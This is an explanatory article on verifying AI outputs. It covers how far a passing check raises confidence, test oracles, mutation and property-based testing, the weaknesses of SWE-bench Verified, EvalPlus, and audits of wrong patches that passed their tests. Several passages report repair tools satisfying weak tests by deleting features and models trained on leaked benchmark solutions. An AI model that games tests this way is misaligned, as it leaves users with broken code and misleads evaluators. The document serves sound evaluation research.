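# Executable checks and learned verifiers for AI outputs: what a pass proves and what it leaves open

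## What a verifier decides and how much a pass is worth

Output verification means checking what an AI model has produced, such as a program, a number, a database query or a summary. Language models write fluently whether or not they are right, so their users and developers need another way to separate good output from bad. A verifier is any procedure that accepts or rejects an output. A company might use one to check a model's output before it enters the accounting system. Benchmark designers use verifiers to score models, and developers use them in training, where an accepted answer earns a reward.

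An executable check is a verifier that reaches its verdict by running code. It may run a program's tests, compare a number with an answer key, execute a query, run a proof checker on a proof, or validate a file against a schema (a formal description of the file's required fields and their value types). A learned verifier is a trained model that judges whether an output is correct or supported. One common kind, the entailment verifier, judges whether a source text supports a claim, and it makes errors. Executable checks and learned verifiers differ only in how they reach a verdict. An executable check can still depend on a model's guess about the correct behaviour, because a language model may have written the tests.

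### From a request to a verdict

Suppose a business receives an invoice for three items at 19.90 and one at 40.30. The goods come to 100.00, and 8% tax brings the total to 108.00, due 30 days after delivery. A clerk asks a model to return the invoice as JSON, a text format of named fields and values that programs can read, and to summarise it in one sentence. The JSON is valid and its total is correct, but it records one item at 59.70 instead of three at 19.90. The summary also has the correct total, but it lists payment as due 30 days after the invoice date instead of after delivery.

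The clerk's requirements are everything the clerk wants to be true of the output, including things nobody wrote down. For example, the stock count should go up by the number of items that arrived, and the payment should leave the account on the right day. The specification is the written part of the requirements: return the line items, tax and total as JSON, and add a summary. It doesn't say that quantities must match the document, since few people would think to include that. A programmer then turns the specification into a check that the JSON parses, that each field has the right type, and that the lines plus tax add up to the total. The check doesn't cover the summary, because none of those operations applies to a sentence. If the output meets these conditions, the check returns only "pass", and the accounting system treats the invoice as correct.

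Turning test results into a verdict can lose information. For *VerifierBench*, Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026) assembled agent tasks from existing benchmarks but excluded all 37 from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work. They excluded 35 of these because the program reading the test results counted skipped tests as passes. In *Patch Correctness in Automated Program Repair*, Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026) say that how far passing tests show that software meets its requirement depends on the behaviours the tests cover, the validity of the expected outcomes and the environment in which the tests ran.

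### Oracles and the two kinds of error

When a check compares an output with an expected result, the source of that result is called the oracle. It can be an answer key, a written rule, an older version of the program, or a person. Barr, Harman and colleagues, in *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, trace the term to a 1978 work by William Howden and use it more broadly, for the whole procedure that tells correct behaviour from incorrect. They also define a "ground truth" oracle that always gives the right answer, but concede that nobody can know it except in trivial cases. There may not even be a single ground truth. *Harden and Catch for Just-in-Time Assured LLM-Based Software Testing* (2025) points out that one engineer's oracle may differ from another's.

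Two test oracles can have identical code but deserve different amounts of trust. *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (Mughal and Bilal, 2026) illustrates this with a function that checks whether a year is a leap year. A test that expects "no" for 1900 may rest on the written calendar rule (years divisible by 100 are not leap years unless they are also divisible by 400) or on whatever a model absorbed in training. Mughal and Bilal advise asking what one would cite to defend the verdict. In just over half of the 83 studies they reviewed, there was no specification to cite. This finding concerns the grounds for a verdict and does not directly measure how often such oracles err.

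A verifier makes a false positive when it accepts a wrong output and a false negative when it rejects a correct one. Some of the testing literature reverses these terms. For example, *A Methodological Analysis of Empirical Studies in Quantum Software Testing* (2026) uses "false negative" for a failed test that someone mistakenly reports as passed. Barr and colleagues call an oracle sound if it makes no false positives and complete if it makes no false negatives. In general, an oracle cannot be both.

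Yin and colleagues describe a false negative. The task was to handle a bank customer's request about credit cards, and the permitted tools included a read-only query for the customer's past disputes. The model that wrote the verifier left this query off the verifier's list of allowed operations, so the verifier rejected all nine valid solutions in the test set because each used the query.

### How far a pass should move belief

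The value of a pass depends on two rates and a starting point. P(pass given correct) is the share of correct outputs that the verifier accepts. P(pass given wrong) is the share of wrong outputs that it accepts, in other words its false positive rate. The starting point, or prior, is the probability that the output is correct before anyone runs the check. The rule is simplest in odds, where a probability of 50% is 1 to 1 and a probability of 5% is 1 to 19:

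odds after a pass = odds before × P(pass given correct) / P(pass given wrong)

This is Bayes' rule applied to the event "the verifier accepted". *Odds Law* (Aksu, 2026) builds a general account of reliability on it. The fraction on the right is the likelihood ratio. If it equals 1, a pass leaves the odds that the output is correct unchanged. If the verifier never accepts a wrong output, the ratio is infinite and a pass means the output is correct.

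Suppose a verifier accepts 95% of correct outputs and 10% of wrong ones. A pass then multiplies the odds that an output is correct by 9.5. For an output with a 50% prior, the odds rise from 1:1 to 9.5:1, a probability of about 90%. With the same verifier, an output with a 5% prior goes from 1:19 to 1:2, or about 33%. Of 2,000 outputs with a 5% prior, the verifier passes 95 of the 100 correct ones and 190 of the 1,900 wrong ones, so two-thirds of the outputs that pass are wrong.

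Priors that low do occur. *MatryoshkaThinking* (2025) writes the same rule as a probability, with the model's pass@1 (the chance that a single attempt is right) as the prior. If a model solves a problem one time in twenty, an answer that passes this verifier is still more likely to be wrong than right.

A rejection has its own likelihood ratio, P(fail given correct) / P(fail given wrong). In the worked example it is 0.05 / 0.90, so a rejection divides the odds that the output is correct by 18 and lowers a 50% prior to about 5%.

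The rates of 0.95 and 0.10 are illustrative, and measured rates can be much worse. Yin and colleagues had 19 models write executable verifiers for 222 tasks, then ran the verifiers on 4,993 hidden solutions already known to be valid or invalid. Depending on the model, the verifiers accepted between 21.1% and 70.2% of the valid solutions and rejected between 79.2% and 96.3% of the invalid ones. Verifiers written by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra accepted 67.4% of valid solutions and rejected 94.6% of invalid ones. Based on those averages, a pass multiplies the odds that a solution is valid by at least 12, more than in the worked example. A missing pass is much weaker evidence, because a solution that started at even odds and was not accepted by an Astra-written verifier could still have about one chance in four of being valid. For verifiers written by Gemini 2.5 Pro, the published figures show only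 that a pass multiplies the odds by at least about 1.8.

These averages can differ from a verifier's reliability on a particular task. For the nine models with per-task records, between 87.9% and 96.0% of the false rejections came from verifiers that rejected every solution to their task, good or bad. A rejection on such a task carries no information, but the same model's verifiers may work well on other tasks. The researchers also constructed the invalid solutions themselves, as near misses, partial solutions and deliberate attacks, and a working model may make a different mix of mistakes.

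A verifier's false positive rate is an average over wrong answers, so it depends on the mix of errors it is measured on. Aksu's rule assumes that, given whether an answer is correct, the verifier's mistakes are independent of the generator's. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) instead lets the chance of false acceptance vary from case to case, so some wrong answers almost never pass and others almost always do. If a model tends to make the errors that a verifier tends to miss, a pass is worth less than the average rate implies.

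*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, reports that one verifier, working without a reference answer, rejected 68% of wrong outputs from a weak generator but only 17% from a stronger one. Even if the verifier had accepted every correct output, a pass would have multiplied the odds that an output was correct by about 3 for the weak generator and 1.2 for the stronger one. The stronger generator's outputs were presumably more likely to be correct before the check, which offsets some of the loss, but a pass adds very little evidence.

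### Which check could catch each invoice error

The same arithmetic applies to the invoice. The model wrote one item at 59.70 instead of three at 19.90, so the lines still come to 100.00 before tax and the invoice passes the sum check. If it had written one item at 19.90, the lines would have come to 60.20 and the invoice would have failed. For the error the model made, P(pass given wrong) equals P(pass given correct), so the ratio is 1, and a pass gives no reason to prefer three items at 19.90 over one at 59.70. A pass is still good evidence that the total is right.

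| Check | One item at 59.70 | Payment counted from the invoice date |
|---|---|---|
| JSON parser and schema | No; 1 and 59.70 are valid values | No; the summary lies outside the JSON |
| Recomputing the total | No; the lines still give 108.00 | No |
| Comparing each field with a correct record | Yes | Only if payment terms are also a field |
| Comparing quantities with the delivery note | Yes, if the note lists three items | No |
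| Entailment verifier, summary against invoice | No; the summary gives no quantities | Possibly |

The checks that catch the wrong quantity all need an oracle outside the model's output, either a correct record or a delivery note on file. The business has no correct record for a new invoice, which is why it asked a model for one. Catching the payment error requires either a check that can interpret the meaning of a sentence or a changed specification that requires the model to return the payment term as a field too. Even then, badly chosen test data could hide the error. A test that works out the due date and compares it with the expected one will pass despite the error if the sample invoice has the same date as the delivery.

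The number of errors a check catches also depends heavily on how much of the record it compares. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) measured this on tool calls, the JSON requests a model uses to run other programs. Out of 500 incorrect calls, a checker that compared only the field names accepted 437. A checker that also compared the tool's name and the argument values accepted 187, and only one that required an exact match with the expected call rejected them all. Exact matching is safe when only one form of answer is acceptable, but otherwise it will reject correct outputs that differ in harmless ways.

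### SWE-bench Verified

Much of the evidence on passing but wrong outputs comes from one software benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks drawn from real issues (bug reports and feature requests) in 12 open-source Python projects on GitHub. Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built the larger parent set, *SWE-bench*, by filtering about 90,000 pull requests, which are proposed code changes, down to 2,294 that had been merged, resolved an issue, and came with at least one test that failed before the change and passed after it. A model receives the text of the issue and the code as it stood before the fix, but not the tests, and must produce a patch, a set of edits to that code. The scoring program applies the patch and runs the fail-to-pass tests, which check the reported problem, and pass-to-pass tests, which passed before the fix and check that the patch hasn't broken other parts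 of the project. The patch counts as a success only if all of these tests pass. The program never compares it with the developers' own patch, which is the reference solution.

The word "Verified" refers to a round of human screening. According to OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), 93 software developers reviewed 1,699 of the tasks, with three developers assigned to each. They flagged 38.3% for underspecified issue descriptions, where information was lost between requirement and specification, and 61.1% for tests that might reject valid solutions, where the check didn't match the specification. Both figures are probably overestimates, because OpenAI kept the most severe of the three labels for each task. It discarded the flagged tasks and drew the 500 from the remainder. The developers mainly looked for ways a task could be unfair to correct patches, and they could report tests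 that were easy to game only in a free-text field.

Models have since come close to the benchmark's maximum score. Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page, which no longer adds new models, lists Claude Opus 5 first at 97.00% as of 1 September 2026. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels the benchmark "Flawed". OpenAI itself stopped reporting scores in February 2026. Its *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) cites tests that reject correct fixes and evidence that models had been trained on some of the problems and solutions. In any case, a score of 97% means that the model produced plausible patches for 97% of the problems. In program repair, a plausible patch is a code change that passes the given tests, whether or not it is correct.

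## How a test suite judges a program

A test suite is a collection of short programs. Each one runs the software under test on a chosen input and compares the result with an expected one. Suppose a shop's requirement is 10% off orders of 100 or more, and a model writes this function:

```
def price(total):
    if total > 100:
        return total * 0.9
    return total
```

The suite tests that an order of 50 costs 50 and an order of 200 costs 180. The function passes both tests but charges the wrong price for an order of exactly 100. It charges 100 instead of 90 because the model wrote "greater than" where the requirement was "or more".

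### The steps of a test run

Errors can enter at every step of a test run. Someone chooses inputs and sets up an environment. Software then executes the program, compares its results with the expected ones, parses the log and reports a verdict.

**Choosing inputs.** Tests at 50 and 200 don't show what happens at 100. Benchmarks for program repair also leave some inputs untested. *From Benchmark Data To Applicable Program Repair* (Chandramohan, Jancic and colleagues, 2025) describes a Java task in which text such as "4.5" should become a decimal number and text without a decimal point should become a whole number. The tests checked only decimals, so a patch that turned everything into a decimal passed. *UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes a curve-fitting function in the plotting library seaborn that had to handle missing data. The test used data with values missing from both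 x and y. One system's patch removed missing values from each column separately and raised an error if the columns then differed in length, so it passed the test but failed on data with a value missing only from x.

**Setting up the environment.** The program needs the right language version and libraries, and a missing library can make every test fail even if the code is correct. For SWE-bench, Jimenez and colleagues built an environment by hand for each release of each project. About half of the candidate tasks then dropped out because something failed to install or run. In *SWE-Factory*, Guo, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave this job to a group of language-model agents. Using GPT-4.1-mini, the agents produced valid tasks for 269 of 671 issues. A working environment can also break later, when outside packages change or disappear. *Re-executing Coding-Agent Evaluations* (2026) lists tools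 that store a project's dependencies so its tests can run again without a network connection.

**Executing the program.** A flaky test passes on one run and fails on another although the code hasn't changed. Random values, timing and leftover files are common causes. *AgentAssay* (2026) cites earlier research in which 2–16% of test failures in large software projects were flaky. *How Far Are We from Detecting Flaky Tests?* (2026) argues that flakiness depends on the execution environment as well as on the test's code. Reading the test therefore often won't reveal the problem. Tests written by coding agents may be somewhat flakier than those written by people. In *Beyond Test Presence* (2026), an automatic scan flagged non-deterministic code in 5.2% of agents' tests and 3.1% of people's, though a flag only marks a test as possibly flaky.

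Flakiness can produce either kind of error, and which is more likely depends on the rule for reruns. If a bug makes a test fail in half of all runs, a developer who reruns a failed test up to twice and accepts the first pass will accept the faulty program 87.5% of the time.

A test may run a program on the right input but check almost nothing about the output. *Improving Code Generation via Small Language Model-as-a-judge* (2026) screened the 230 tasks of CoderEval, a code-generation benchmark, for faulty tests. A function with no body passed the tests in 9 tasks, and a function that only returned an empty value or zero passed in 17 more. Another 20 tasks had a reference solution that failed its own tests, and 3 had flaky tests, which left 181 usable tasks. These checks are all easy to run, and none requires judging what the correct output is.

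The comparison also has to be independent of the program under test. Wu and colleagues describe an early experiment in repairing the PHP interpreter, in which the patched interpreter helped judge its own tests.

**Parsing the log.** A test framework prints its results as text, and a parser must extract each test's name and status. SWE-bench uses a separate parser for each project, averaging 23 lines of code. Yu and colleagues found that when a Django test's log entry spread over two lines, the parser recorded the phrase "Regression for #9362" as the test's name. The benchmark's lists of required tests had been built with the same parsers, so any test they missed was left off the list, and a patch could break that test and still pass. After the parser and lists were corrected, 79 patches that had passed SWE-bench Verified failed.

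Guo and colleagues avoid parsing logs by using the exit code, a number a program returns when it ends, with zero for success. The exit code matched manual inspection in all 2,085 logs. But it gives only one result for the whole run, so it can't show which tests ran or whether the framework skipped any.

SWE-bench counts a required test that is missing from the log as a failure, so a run that crashes halfway can't count as a success. *Characterizing the Failure Modes of LLMs in Resolving Real-World GitHub Issues* (2026) points out that a partial fix, a fix that breaks something else and a patch that doesn't apply all receive the same final score.

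Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, separates two questions about a verifier: whether it ran reliably on the intended code, and whether it distinguishes acceptable from unacceptable behaviour. Better environments and parsers help only with the first. The tests for the discount function could run perfectly every time and still miss the bug at 100.

### Tests that must change and tests that must not

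Suppose the function is already in use and a customer complains about paying full price on an order of 100. A maintainer adds a test that expects 90. It fails on the current code and should pass after the repair, which makes it a fail-to-pass test. The initial failure shows that the test can detect this bug. The tests at 50 and 200 already pass and should still pass after the repair, which makes them pass-to-pass tests.

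A wrong patch can still pass all of these tests. If a model changes "greater than 100" to "greater than 50", all three tests pass, but the shop starts giving a discount on orders of 60. In SWE-bench, 60% of tasks have only one fail-to-pass test, and the median task has 51 pass-to-pass tests.

A test can also fail before the fix for an uninformative reason. If it calls a function that exists only in the reference solution, it can't run on the old code, and it will later reject any patch that gives the function another name. Jimenez and colleagues removed tasks whose logs showed this kind of error before the fix. The exit code doesn't distinguish an error from an ordinary failure. When Guo and colleagues used exit codes to select fail-to-pass tasks automatically, 92% of the selections agreed with manual labels, and all the wrong selections were tests that couldn't run before the fix.

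### Coverage and mutation testing

Coverage is the share of a program's code that the tests execute. Branch coverage measures how many of the possible outcomes of each decision in the code the tests reach. The discount function has one decision. The order of 50 takes one branch and the order of 200 takes the other, so the two tests reach 100% branch coverage without finding the bug.

Low coverage is informative because a test can't find a fault in code that never runs. High coverage is weaker evidence because it shows only that the lines ran. Whether a wrong result counts as a failure depends on the comparison in the test. A test that calls a function and checks nothing adds as much coverage as one that makes the same call and checks the result.

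Mutation testing measures fault detection more directly. A tool makes small changes to a program to create faulty versions, called mutants, and runs the tests on each. A test "kills" a mutant if it fails on it. The table shows four mutants of a correct version of the discount function. The first two tests are the original ones.

| Change to the correct function | 50 gives 50 | 200 gives 180 | 100 gives 90 | 99 gives 99 |
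|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discount only below 100 | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| 20% off instead of 10% | Pass | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| "Greater than 100" | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| "99 or more" | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail |

The original tests have full coverage but kill only two of the four mutants. The two that survive show that the suite needs tests on either side of the threshold.

In practice the tester may have only the model's faulty function. Changing its "greater than" to "or more" creates a mutant that also passes both tests, which shows that neither test checks an order of exactly 100. Mutation testing can't determine which version is right, so the tester has to check the requirement. If the tester instead runs the faulty function and copies its answer into a new test, that test will require an answer of 100, and the correct repair will fail it.

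Some mutants can't be killed because they behave exactly like the original. If all prices are in whole cents, "more than 99.99" means the same as "100 or more". A larger limitation is that the tool can only alter code that exists. If the shop also wanted to exclude gift cards from the discount and the model left out that rule, the tool has no line about gift cards to mutate.

### What a clean run says about the failure rate

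Suppose a program fails on a fraction *p* of the inputs it will meet. If a tester draws *n* inputs independently from the same population and can recognise every failure, the chance of seeing none is

(1 − *p*)^*n*

Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for *p* gives approximately 3/*n*. After 300 random tests without a failure, the tester can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most about 1%, because a program with a higher failure rate would pass all 300 less than 5% of the time.

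If a program passes *n* random tests, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/*n*, so bringing the bound down to 0.1% takes about 3,000 passing tests. With only 300 random tests, the probability of missing a bug that affects 0.1% of inputs is 0.999^300, or about 74%. If the output comparison detects only half of the failures, the bound doubles to about 6/*n*.

Most test suites don't meet the assumptions behind this formula. People choose inputs that seem important or easy to calculate, and the same misunderstanding can affect several choices. The median SWE-bench task has about 52 required tests. If these were independent random draws, passing them all would only limit the failure rate to about 6%. Because they aren't, passing them all doesn't establish even that limit.

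Hand-picked tests are still good for finding particular mistakes. If order totals were spread evenly from 0 to 200 in whole cents, the discount function would be wrong on one amount out of 20,001, and 300 random tests would miss the bug 98.5% of the time. A tester who checks the boundary would find it with one test. Random tests are useful when they all pass, because the result puts a statistical limit on how often the program fails.

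That number applies only to the population sampled. If the shop sells a popular item for exactly 100 and 2% of real orders have that total, the program fails on 2% of real orders. A test on 300 randomly chosen real orders would then miss the bug only about 0.2% of the time.

### The oracle problem

Generating test inputs is easy, but knowing the right result for each one is often hard. Software testing researchers call this the oracle problem. Elaine Weyuker, in *On Testing Non-Testable Programs* (1982), described a program as non-testable if no oracle exists for it or if the correct output is too difficult to work out in practice. One of her examples is a program that people write because they don't know the answer. Barr and colleagues count written rules, older versions of the program, people, and implicit signs of failure, such as crashes, as oracles.

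Crashes are the easiest failures to detect because no one has to work out an expected output. Wu and colleagues describe Opad, a tool that checks only for crashes and memory errors. It rejected 321 of 427 patches that other assessments had labelled incorrect. Opad wouldn't help with the discount function, because charging the wrong price doesn't cause a crash.

In *property-based testing*, the tester writes a rule that every correct output must obey, and a tool generates many inputs to try to break it. For the discount, one rule might be that the price never exceeds the order total and never falls below 90% of it. The faulty function obeys this rule on every input, including 100. A stronger rule, that every order of 100 or more costs exactly 90% of its total, would catch the bug as soon as the tool tried 100, but writing it means restating the whole requirement. Such rules help most when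 an answer is harder to produce than to check. A sorted list, for example, must be in order and contain the same items as the original.

*Differential testing* needs a second program that does the same job. The tester runs both on the same inputs and investigates any disagreement. If the shop has an older pricing program that handles 100 correctly, comparing the two at that amount reveals the bug. If the same model wrote both programs, they may share the mistake, and the comparison would then miss it.

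When two programs disagree, the disagreement doesn't show which one is wrong. Wu and colleagues report a study that tested 638 patches for Java bugs by comparing each with the developer's fix. The generated tests caught 274 of the 381 patches previously labelled wrong. They also flagged 16 of the 257 patches labelled correct. On inspection, ten of those 16 were wrong and the other six were false alarms, partly because some inputs were invalid and some developers' fixes had quirks.

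*Metamorphic testing* checks whether the outputs for two or more related inputs have the expected relation. *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (2026) describes it as a method for cases where no direct oracle is available. For any order of 100 or more, doubling the order should double the price. The faulty function breaks this relation by charging 100 for an order of 100 and 180 for an order of 200. The test therefore exposes the bug without anyone supplying either correct price. A function that wrongly gave 20% off would satisfy the same relation and pass.

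The relation itself can also be wrong. Under this shop's rule, an order of 99 costs 99 and an order of 100 costs 90. A test based on the plausible assumption that a larger order never costs less than a smaller one would therefore reject the correct program.

### EvalPlus

*Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (Liu, Xia and colleagues, 2023) measured how much a larger test suite changes the scores of coding models. The starting point was HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 short Python tasks with an average of 9.6 tests each. In one task, the program had to return the common elements of two lists in sorted order. ChatGPT's program passed the tests but was wrong, because it sorted the elements and then converted the result to a set, a data type that doesn't preserve order.

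For each task, EvalPlus shows ChatGPT the reference solution and asks for difficult inputs, which gives about 30 starting points. It then alters those inputs according to their type, for example by adding 1 to a number or repeating an item in a list, until it has about 1,000 more. Mutating inputs this way differs from mutation testing, which changes the program. For 83 tasks, the researchers wrote conditions that filter out invalid inputs. EvalPlus then compares a program's outputs with the reference solution's, a method called differential testing. The new benchmark, HumanEval+, has an average of 764.1 tests per task.

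Because the reference solutions served as the oracle, Liu and colleagues rewrote all of them and found defects in 18 of the originals. Ten had faulty logic, five mishandled edge cases and three were too slow. One solution was supposed to recognise valid dates, but a missing pair of brackets made it reject the 31st of every month. The original tests had missed this. A later study, *Understanding the Characteristics of LLM-Generated Property-Based Tests in Exploring Edge Cases* (2025), ran the extended tests on the original solutions and found that 21 of the 164 failed. It excluded five of those because their task descriptions were too ambiguous to tell whether the solution had a bug.

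Liu and colleagues evaluated 26 models, and nearly all scored lower on the larger suite, HumanEval+. GPT-4 fell from 88.4% to 76.2%. Some rankings also changed, because the weaker tests had raised some models' scores more than others'. On the original tests, ChatGPT tied with WizardCoder-CodeLlama at 73.2% and beat Phind-CodeLlama, which scored 71.3%. On HumanEval+, ChatGPT scored 63.4%, below WizardCoder at 64.6% and Phind at 67.1%.

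The researchers also looked for a small set of extra tests that would do most of the work, which allows a comparison of coverage with fault detection. Each reduced suite kept the original tests and added a few from the larger one. GPT-4's scores show how many of its wrong programs each selection caught:

| Extra tests chosen to preserve | Average tests per task | GPT-4's score |
|---|---|---|
| No extra tests (HumanEval) | 9.6 | 88.4% |
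| Branch coverage | 11.3 | 86.0% |
| Killed mutants | 11.4 | 82.9% |
| Detection of other models' wrong programs | 13.8 | 78.7% |
| All tests (HumanEval+) | 764.1 | 76.2% |

For GPT-4, tests chosen for coverage recovered 2.4 of the 12.2 points, and tests chosen to kill mutants recovered 5.5. But for the 6-billion-parameter version of CodeGen, an older model, the mutant-killing tests caught no wrong programs that the original tests had missed, while the coverage tests caught one. Tests that had caught other models' real mistakes were the most effective for both models, though that set was also slightly larger.

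EvalPlus's approach spread to other benchmarks. *Reward-Free Code Alignment from Pretrained or Fine-Tuned LLM* (2026) uses HumanEval+ and MBPP+, which has 378 tasks and 35 times as many tests as its predecessor. It also uses EvoEval, 828 systematically modified problems meant to avoid ones that models have seen in training, and EvalPerf, which measures whether code is efficient as well as correct.

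Adding inputs strengthens a test suite only where the task description determines the right answer. *Specification Grounding Drives Test Effectiveness for LLM Code* (2026) used EvalPlus's tests to judge programs for 24 HumanEval problems and concluded that bugs from incomplete specifications are largely absent from such well-defined tasks. These bugs are more likely in ordinary software work, where requests specify less. Yu and colleagues also point out that EvalPlus can alter a list or a number, but a test for a large project may involve several files and depend on other packages. Detecting wrong patches that pass the tests in such projects requires other methods.

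### When passing tests are strong evidence

Edsger Dijkstra wrote in *Notes on Structured Programming* (1970) that testing can show the presence of bugs but never their absence. Most programs have too many possible inputs to test them all. A function that takes two 32-bit integers has about 18 quintillion possible input pairs, and checking a billion of them per second would take nearly 600 years. A mathematical proof can cover all of them at once if someone can state and prove the right property.

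Random testing can still give a tight bound on the failure rate when running the program and checking the answer both take little compute. A sorting function suits this approach because a few lines of independent code can confirm that the output is in order and that no items are missing. Three million random lists without a failure would put the failure rate below about one in a million, for lists of the kind the tester generated.

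A tester can try every input if there are few enough. If the shop accepts orders up to 10,000 in whole cents, the discount function has 1,000,001 possible inputs, which an ordinary computer can run in seconds. The expected prices should come from the written rule, not from the function or the model that wrote it. If every price matches and the function depends only on the order total, the function follows the rule for every order in that range. Here, the comparison would fail at 100.00 because of the original mistake. At 100.01, the expected price would be unclear, because 10% off gives 90.009 and the rule doesn't say how to round it.

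## Wrong patches that passed their tests

The shop's discount function passed its two tests but failed on an order of exactly 100. Researchers have similarly checked thousands of patches that had passed a benchmark's tests, by running more tests and sometimes reading the code. The share they found to be wrong ranges from under 2% to over a third, and much of that spread comes from which patches they examined and what they counted as wrong.

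### Early repair tools

The problem is older than coding agents. The first tools for automated program repair edited a faulty program until some version passed its tests, then returned that version as the fix. In 2015 Zichao Qi and colleagues re-examined patches from such tools. Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) recount in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* that most of the patches that passed their tests were equivalent to a single edit deleting the feature in question. Deleting a feature can easily satisfy a weak test suite, for instance if the failing test only checks that the program doesn't crash.

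Also in 2015, Edward Smith and colleagues gave repair tools one set of tests and judged the results with another, independently written set. As Wu and colleagues summarise the study, tools given stronger tests did better on the held-out ones. Keeping patches small didn't stop them from fitting the visible tests too closely, and novice programmers' patches had the same problem. A later team read 84 patches that had passed their tests for bugs in Defects4J, a collection of real Java faults, and judged only 11 correct.

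Those rates don't apply to SWE-bench. The early tools had access to the tests and could search for any patch that passed them, whereas a SWE-bench agent never has access to the tests used to score it. When its wrong patch passes, it is usually because the tests don't check the behaviour it got wrong.

### Running the rest of the developers' tests

SWE-bench takes its required tests only from the test files that developers changed in the original pull request. A patch can therefore pass even if it breaks something that the project's other test files check. To measure how often this happens, Wang and colleagues ran each project's full set of test files on all 877 passing patches that three systems (CodeStory, LearnByInteract and OpenHands) had produced for SWE-bench Verified. A patch failed if any test passed with the reference solution but not with the patch. They reran those tests 20 times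 on the reference solution to remove flaky ones, and ignored failures that concerned only coding style.

Of the 877 patches, 68 (7.8%) failed, and the three systems' scores fell by 3.8 to 5.2 percentage points. One of CodeStory's patches changed how Django, a web framework, encodes session data, and then failed a test of the existing decoding function, apparently because the encoding and decoding no longer matched. Failures like this are good evidence that a patch is wrong, since the project's developers wrote the tests and the reference solution passes them. They are also easy to find, because the tests already exist.

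In UTBoost, the study that found the log-parser faults, Yu and colleagues also had a language model write new tests, and they identified 26 tasks in SWE-bench Verified whose tests were insufficient. Earlier auditors had mostly read patches by hand, which has to be repeated for every new system, while an added test can also score future submissions. One such manual audit, *SWE-Bench+* (2024), examined a single agent on the full SWE-bench. According to *TESTJACK* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the agent's score fell from 12.47% to 3.97% once the auditors excluded patches that had passed because of weak tests or leaked solutions. A patch copied from a leaked solution may well be correct, so that drop doesn't measure wrong patches alone.

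### A wrong patch and the input that exposes it

SymPy is a Python library for symbolic mathematics. Normally it simplifies expressions as it creates them, but users can switch this off with a setting called `evaluate`. One SWE-bench Verified issue reported that with the setting off, creating a point at the ordinary coordinates (1, 2) failed with an error about imaginary coordinates. SymPy raises that error when a condition holds. Here is the condition, slightly simplified, in three versions:

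```
# Original code
any(c.is_number and im(c) for c in coords)

# CodeStory's patch
evaluate and any(c.is_number and im(c) for c in coords)

# Reference solution
any(c.is_number and im(c).is_zero is False for c in coords)
```

The function `im` returns a number's imaginary part. For a real number this is zero, which Python treats as false, so the condition doesn't hold. With evaluation off, `im` returned something that Python treated as true for any number, so every point looked imaginary. The reference solution explicitly tests whether the imaginary part is non-zero. CodeStory's patch makes the reported example work by skipping the check whenever evaluation is off.

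The call `Point2D(I, 1, evaluate=False)`, where `I` is the square root of −1, exposes the mistake. SymPy raises the error with the reference solution, but with CodeStory's patch it creates a point with an imaginary coordinate. The error is almost certainly the right behaviour, because SymPy rejected this input before the patch and the issue didn't include a request to change that.

### When a difference is not yet an error

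Wang and colleagues found this input with PatchDiff, a tool they built to look for differences between a patch and the reference solution. PatchDiff runs the project's tests and records which functions lead to the changed code. For up to ten of those functions, it gives both patches to a language model, GPT-4o mini, and asks for tests that pass with one patch and fail with the other. It then runs each test 20 times per patch to filter out flaky ones.

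PatchDiff found a difference for 260 of the 877 patches (29.6%), and 215 of those had passed all the developers' tests. A difference doesn't show whether the patch is at fault, so the researchers inspected 77 of the 260 by hand, comparing the code with the issue. They judged 22 patches wrong and 4 correct, and couldn't decide on the other 51.

The four correct patches differed from the reference solutions for two harmless reasons. In two cases, the reference solution included a change unrelated to the issue. In the other two, the test used an input the program was never meant to handle, so neither result was wrong.

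The 51 uncertain cases are harder to judge because the issues don't fully specify the correct behavior. In one, saving a Matplotlib figure to a file crashed because the figure held a canvas object that Python couldn't store. CodeStory's patch left the canvas out when saving, so the loaded figure had none. The developers' patch kept the canvas accessible after loading. The issue described only the crash, so it's unclear whether someone who had asked for the fix would have cared about the canvas.

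Of the 22 wrong patches, 11 fixed the reported problem but broke something else, as the SymPy patch did. Six fixed the problem for only some inputs. Three contained an unnecessary change that did damage, and two had plain coding errors, such as handling an exception type the code never defined. Half of the 22 had passed all the developers' tests.

To estimate a rate for all 877 patches, the researchers assumed that the sample was typical of the 260. That gives about 74 wrong patches. Another 23 had failed the developers' tests without PatchDiff finding a difference, which brings the total to about 97, or 11%. This would inflate the systems' scores by about 6.4 points (the paper's abstract gives 6.2). The estimate counts none of the uncertain patches as wrong, and counting all of them as wrong would raise it to about 31%. Both figures also treat a patch as correct if it passed the developers'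 tests and PatchDiff found no difference, although GPT-4o mini may have failed to generate an input that would have exposed one.

### Tests designed to reject wrong patches

*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026), a later study with the same first author as UTBoost, tried to build test suites strict enough that no human would need to read the patches. GPT-5 reads the issue, the reference solution and the existing tests, writes more tests, and then adds tests for any lines connected with the change that no test has run. Next it writes mutants, which here are altered versions of the reference solution that still pass the original tests. For a file reader meant to ignore capitalisation, one mutant accepted "NO" and "no" but not "No".

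Three language models vote on whether each mutant behaves like the reference solution. If a mutant that behaves differently passes the tests, GPT-5 writes a test to reject it. If an equivalent mutant fails, a test is too strict and GPT-5 loosens it. People who labelled 100 of the mutants agreed with the vote on 98.

Tests aimed at mutants added more than tests aimed at coverage, much as they did for GPT-4 in EvalPlus. The first batch of generated tests rejected at least one previously passing patch in 190 of the 500 tasks. Adding tests for unexecuted lines raised that number to 198, and adding tests aimed at mutants raised it to 251.

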